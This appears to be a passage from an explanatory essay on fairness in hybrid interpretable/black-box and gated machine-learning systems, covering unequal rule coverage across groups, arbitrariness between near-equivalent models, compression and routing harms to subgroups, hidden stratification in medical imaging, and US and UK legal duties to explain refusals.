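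Coverage, the share of people who get the rules, differed widely between groups in nearly every combination of dataset, method and attribute. In several cases the gap approached 1, meaning almost everyone in one group got the rules and almost everyone in another got the black box. With Hybrid Rule Sets on COMPAS, African-American defendants generally had the lowest coverage of the three racial groups.

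The gaps were largest when overall coverage was between 25% and 75%. Depending on the method, 67% to 89% of the combinations showed a statistically significant rise and fall in the gap as coverage increased. This is partly arithmetic, since with two groups of equal size, the gap can reach 100 points at 50% coverage but can't exceed 20 points at 10% coverage, where at most a fifth of one group can be covered. Still, much of the free coverage reported for tabular data lies in or near this middle range, so people would want to use hybrids in this range.

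### Arbitrary access

Even within a group, who gets a readable decision can depend on which of many equally good hybrids the developer happened to train. We have already seen coverage jump between runs with different random seeds. The 2026 study measures the effect on each person. If $f$ is the share of the near-equivalent hybrids whose rules cover that person, the arbitrariness is

$$\text{ICA} = 1 - 2\left|f - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

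The score is 0 if all the hybrids treat a person the same way and 1 if they split evenly. If 30% of the hybrids cover someone, the score is 0.6, and two hybrids picked at random would disagree about that person 42% of the time.

Arbitrariness was also highest at intermediate coverage for all four methods. The measure probably overstates the problem somewhat, because each band is wide. A hybrid with 50% coverage and one with 25% can be in the same band, and the first will cover some people the second does not, even if the smaller region lies entirely inside the larger. That difference comes from how much coverage the developer asked for.

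### What equal coverage costs

Since many hybrids are about equally accurate, a developer can look for one whose rules cover groups more evenly. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* adds a limit $\eta$ on the difference in coverage between groups to both HybridCORELS algorithms. With $\eta = 0.05$, if the rules cover 60% of men, they must cover between 55% and 65% of women. The search enforces this limit the same way it enforces the minimum coverage.

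The limit applied only to the training data, yet it greatly reduced the disparity on test data for all three datasets. It cost little:

- **Accuracy** stayed about the same. It fell slightly in some settings and rose slightly in others. For gender on COMPAS, it held up even with $\eta = 0.01$.
- **Sparsity** hardly suffered, since the lists grew by few rules or none.
- **Fairness of the predictions** often improved, though not everywhere. The largest gains were at high coverage. On COMPAS, tightening $\eta$ for gender from 0.25 to 0.05 lowered the gap in how many actual reoffenders the model identified from about 25 points to 18. The gap in how many people it predicted would reoffend fell from about 22 points to 16.
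- **Arbitrariness** didn't change noticeably. The limit controls what share of a group gets the rules, but it doesn't determine which members do.

These results are a strong reason to check the disparity before choosing a hybrid. But equal coverage can conflict with avoiding violations. The self-employed applicants above would be better off if the gate sent more of them to the black box, and a limit on disparity could prevent that. The harm would barely change overall accuracy, because there are so few of these applicants. A developer who imposes the limit should therefore also compare violation rates by group.

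### When the simple model is confidently wrong about a group

Selective classifiers, which answer only when they are confident, show how a gate can favour groups that were already doing well. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested them on five datasets with known shortcuts. They divided each dataset into groups by label and by the feature behind the shortcut, such as whether a pair of sentences in MultiNLI contains a negation. When the model answered only the half of MultiNLI it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model became more selective.

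Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. In this example, each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model answers when its confidence is at least 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on everyone | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
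| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 71% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 34% | 29% |

The gap between the first two groups grows from 22 points to 24, and the third group does worse than before, because most of the model's confident answers about it are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions with a fairly common shape, a stricter threshold raises accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if accuracy starts below.

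Training the model to minimise its loss on the worst group partly solved the problem. Accuracy became more similar across groups, and stricter thresholds then helped the worst group too. But this method needs group labels for the training data.

A confidence gate is a selective classifier that sends the inputs it rejects to a black box, so these results apply directly to its accuracy on the inputs it keeps. They are less informative about violations, because a black box that has learned the same shortcut will be wrong about many of the same people. Jones and colleagues chose datasets known to contain shortcuts, so the gaps may be smaller on other datasets.

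Low confidence causes the opposite problem, because people whose predictions have low confidence are sent to the black box. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), confidence thresholds withhold answers most often from the smallest subgroups. But not every group that might seem at risk is affected. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that models students' knowledge withheld 19–22% of its predictions for every gender category. The rate did rise with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

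### What smaller networks lose

Experiments on compressed networks show what can happen when a smaller model takes over every input, without a gate. Pruning removes some of a network's weights, and quantization stores the weights less precisely. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly relative to the average:

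| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear affected by chance. The first count is therefore weak evidence, but the others are far too high to be explained by chance. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

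Some of these losses matter less than others. With 90% of the weights removed, the most common prediction changed on about 10% of the test images, and the full networks classified only 40% of those correctly. People who examined a sample of the affected images judged 20% to have a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. Many of the affected images also showed several objects, any of which could have been the answer.

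A follow-up looked at people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but false positives rose by 50% for men and 6% for women. They connect this to how rare blond men were, at 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. The rest of their results complicate the picture. The rates after pruning below are calculated from the increases they report:

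| Error | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, but labelled blond | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Blond, but missed | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 8.9% |

Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes, but failures to detect blond hair increased more for women. The difference by age was clearer, with errors rising by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace such effects to differences between groups in the size of the gradients their examples produce during training and in how close those examples lie to the decision boundary.

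Newer studies also disagree about who is harmed. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) measured the time speakers need to correct a speech recogniser's mistakes. Pruning half the weights of one model increased the gap between Black and Asian speakers by 111%. Some quantized models narrowed the gap between accents, but only because results for the best-served accent got proportionally worse. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) still describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question.

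*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 compression methods on three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the models lost a larger proportion of their knowledge about well-known subjects than about obscure ones. Even mild compression, which barely affected standard measures, made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong on one set of questions. Averages also hid changes in bias. With one method, a model's preference for stereotypical answers rose by about 6 points on examples about men and fell by about 4 on examples about women, so the overall score hardly changed.

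A gate could prevent some of these losses by sending the affected inputs to the larger model, so the studies don't predict how much harm a hybrid would do. They do show that accuracy can drop a lot for some group even when average accuracy drops only a little, and that we can't identify that group by rarity alone.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Sometimes the data has no label for the group on which a model does badly. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the network was worse at finding the untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. These patients were only 20% of the cases,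 and the dataset didn't record who had a drain. A radiologist discovered the pattern while looking through the network's mistakes.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare that approach with two others. In the first, experts decide in advance which subtypes to label. This showed that a hip-fracture detector found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones, but the method misses any subtype the experts didn't think of. In the second, an algorithm sorts cases into clusters and compares their error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the patients in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The clustering method found almost nothing useful in X-rays of limbs.

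*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing patients by recorded attributes can't reveal failures caused by how an image was taken. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) looks for hidden groups when records are incomplete.

With a hybrid, reviewers can also search by looking at inputs in the region where the two models disagree, which requires no labels for groups or outcomes. Hooker and colleagues proposed a similar method for compressed networks and found that under-represented kinds of people were unusually common among the disagreements. The method would miss the patients without drains if both models relied on the drain.

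### Shorter questions, weaker models

A gate can treat groups differently because of how they write. Some systems send short queries to a small language model on the assumption that they are easy. People learning English often leave out words such as articles, which makes their sentences shorter. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, simulated this kind of routing with 37,704 learners' sentences and corrected versions of them. The router sent 1,272 of the originals to a weaker model than their corrections and 474 to a stronger one. African American English and Indian English had the same disadvantage in a test with 279 questions. Measures of reading difficulty didn't consistently show this disadvantage, and some favoured the learners.

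The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that routing to save money could give some groups worse answers without anyone noticing. Koul found no significant loss of accuracy from the routing itself, although the test questions were short and similar in length, which left little room for an effect. The models themselves mattered much more. The strongest one, a version of Claude, answered 60% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52% in African American English and 48% in Indian English, so sending everyone to it would not have removed the gap.

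### Are some readable decisions better than none?

Frost and colleagues defend partial explanation by arguing that a large part of the population can have both accurate predictions and explanations, even when the rest can't. If a hybrid replaces a black box at equal accuracy, some people gain an explanation and nobody loses one. They concede that hybrids may be unsuitable where regulators require explanations for everyone.

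One objection is that a hybrid gives reasons to the people who need them least. In the bank example from the first section, the hybrid makes 240 errors among the 6,000 applicants in the simple model's region and 600 among the 4,000 outside it. So 71% of the people it misjudges have no readable decision to challenge. They can find out why the gate sent them to the black box, but not why the black box refused them. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the reasons that language models give for decisions, argues that if people have a right to an explanation, explanations must be equally informative across groups. A hybrid that gives some people the actual rule and others an approximation of a black box would struggle to meet that standard.

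Whom the hybrid helps or harms depends on what it replaces. If it replaces the black box, 6,000 applicants gain a readable decision with no loss of accuracy. If it replaces a simple model used for everyone, 4,000 applicants lose their readable decisions, but the errors among them fall from 1,200 to 600. Frost and colleagues' argument is convincing in the first case. In the second, someone has to decide whether 600 fewer errors justify leaving 4,000 people without readable decisions, and the applicants might not choose as the bank does.

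*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could also misuse deferral, using uncertainty as an excuse to withhold decisions from people they would rather not serve. A readable gate makes this easier to detect, but only if outsiders can inspect it.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. Regulation B, which implements that Act, requires the statement of reasons to "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, and saying only that a black-box model rejected the application would presumably be insufficient for the same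 reason.

This duty applies whichever model made the decision. The hybrid's rules meet it only for the people they refuse, so the lender still needs reasons for everyone the black box refuses. The text doesn't require a readable model, so the lender could try post-hoc explanations, though these have the weaknesses Rudin describes.

Overall coverage is therefore the wrong measure of how many refused applicants get a readable reason. Suppose the bank's rules handle 6,000 applicants and refuse 500 of them, while the black box handles 4,000 and refuses 1,500. Coverage is 60%, but only 25% of the refused applicants get a readable reason. If the rules only approved people, that share would be zero. This could easily happen, since the rules with the highest coverage often predict the common, favourable outcome, such as "no default".

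The gate may also be open to legal challenge in Britain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse systems that hide uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker, so that some people's cases are decided with AI and others' without it. They argue that applying the same uncertainty threshold to everyone can be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. A claimant would have to show that the threshold puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation could then defend it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but the defence is harder if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

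A hybrid also sends people through two different decision processes, but the disadvantage is the lack of a readable reason, whereas Sargeant and colleagues are concerned with slower and less consistent human decisions. A court might not treat the two disadvantages alike. If it did, a large gap in coverage would be difficult to defend, given the finding that developers can even out coverage with almost no loss of accuracy.

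Frost and colleagues' lists of refusal rules come closest to what American credit law requires, but the black box can still refuse applicants who pass the rules. For every refusal to come from a rule, the lender would have to approve all of those applicants, leaving no decisions to the black box.
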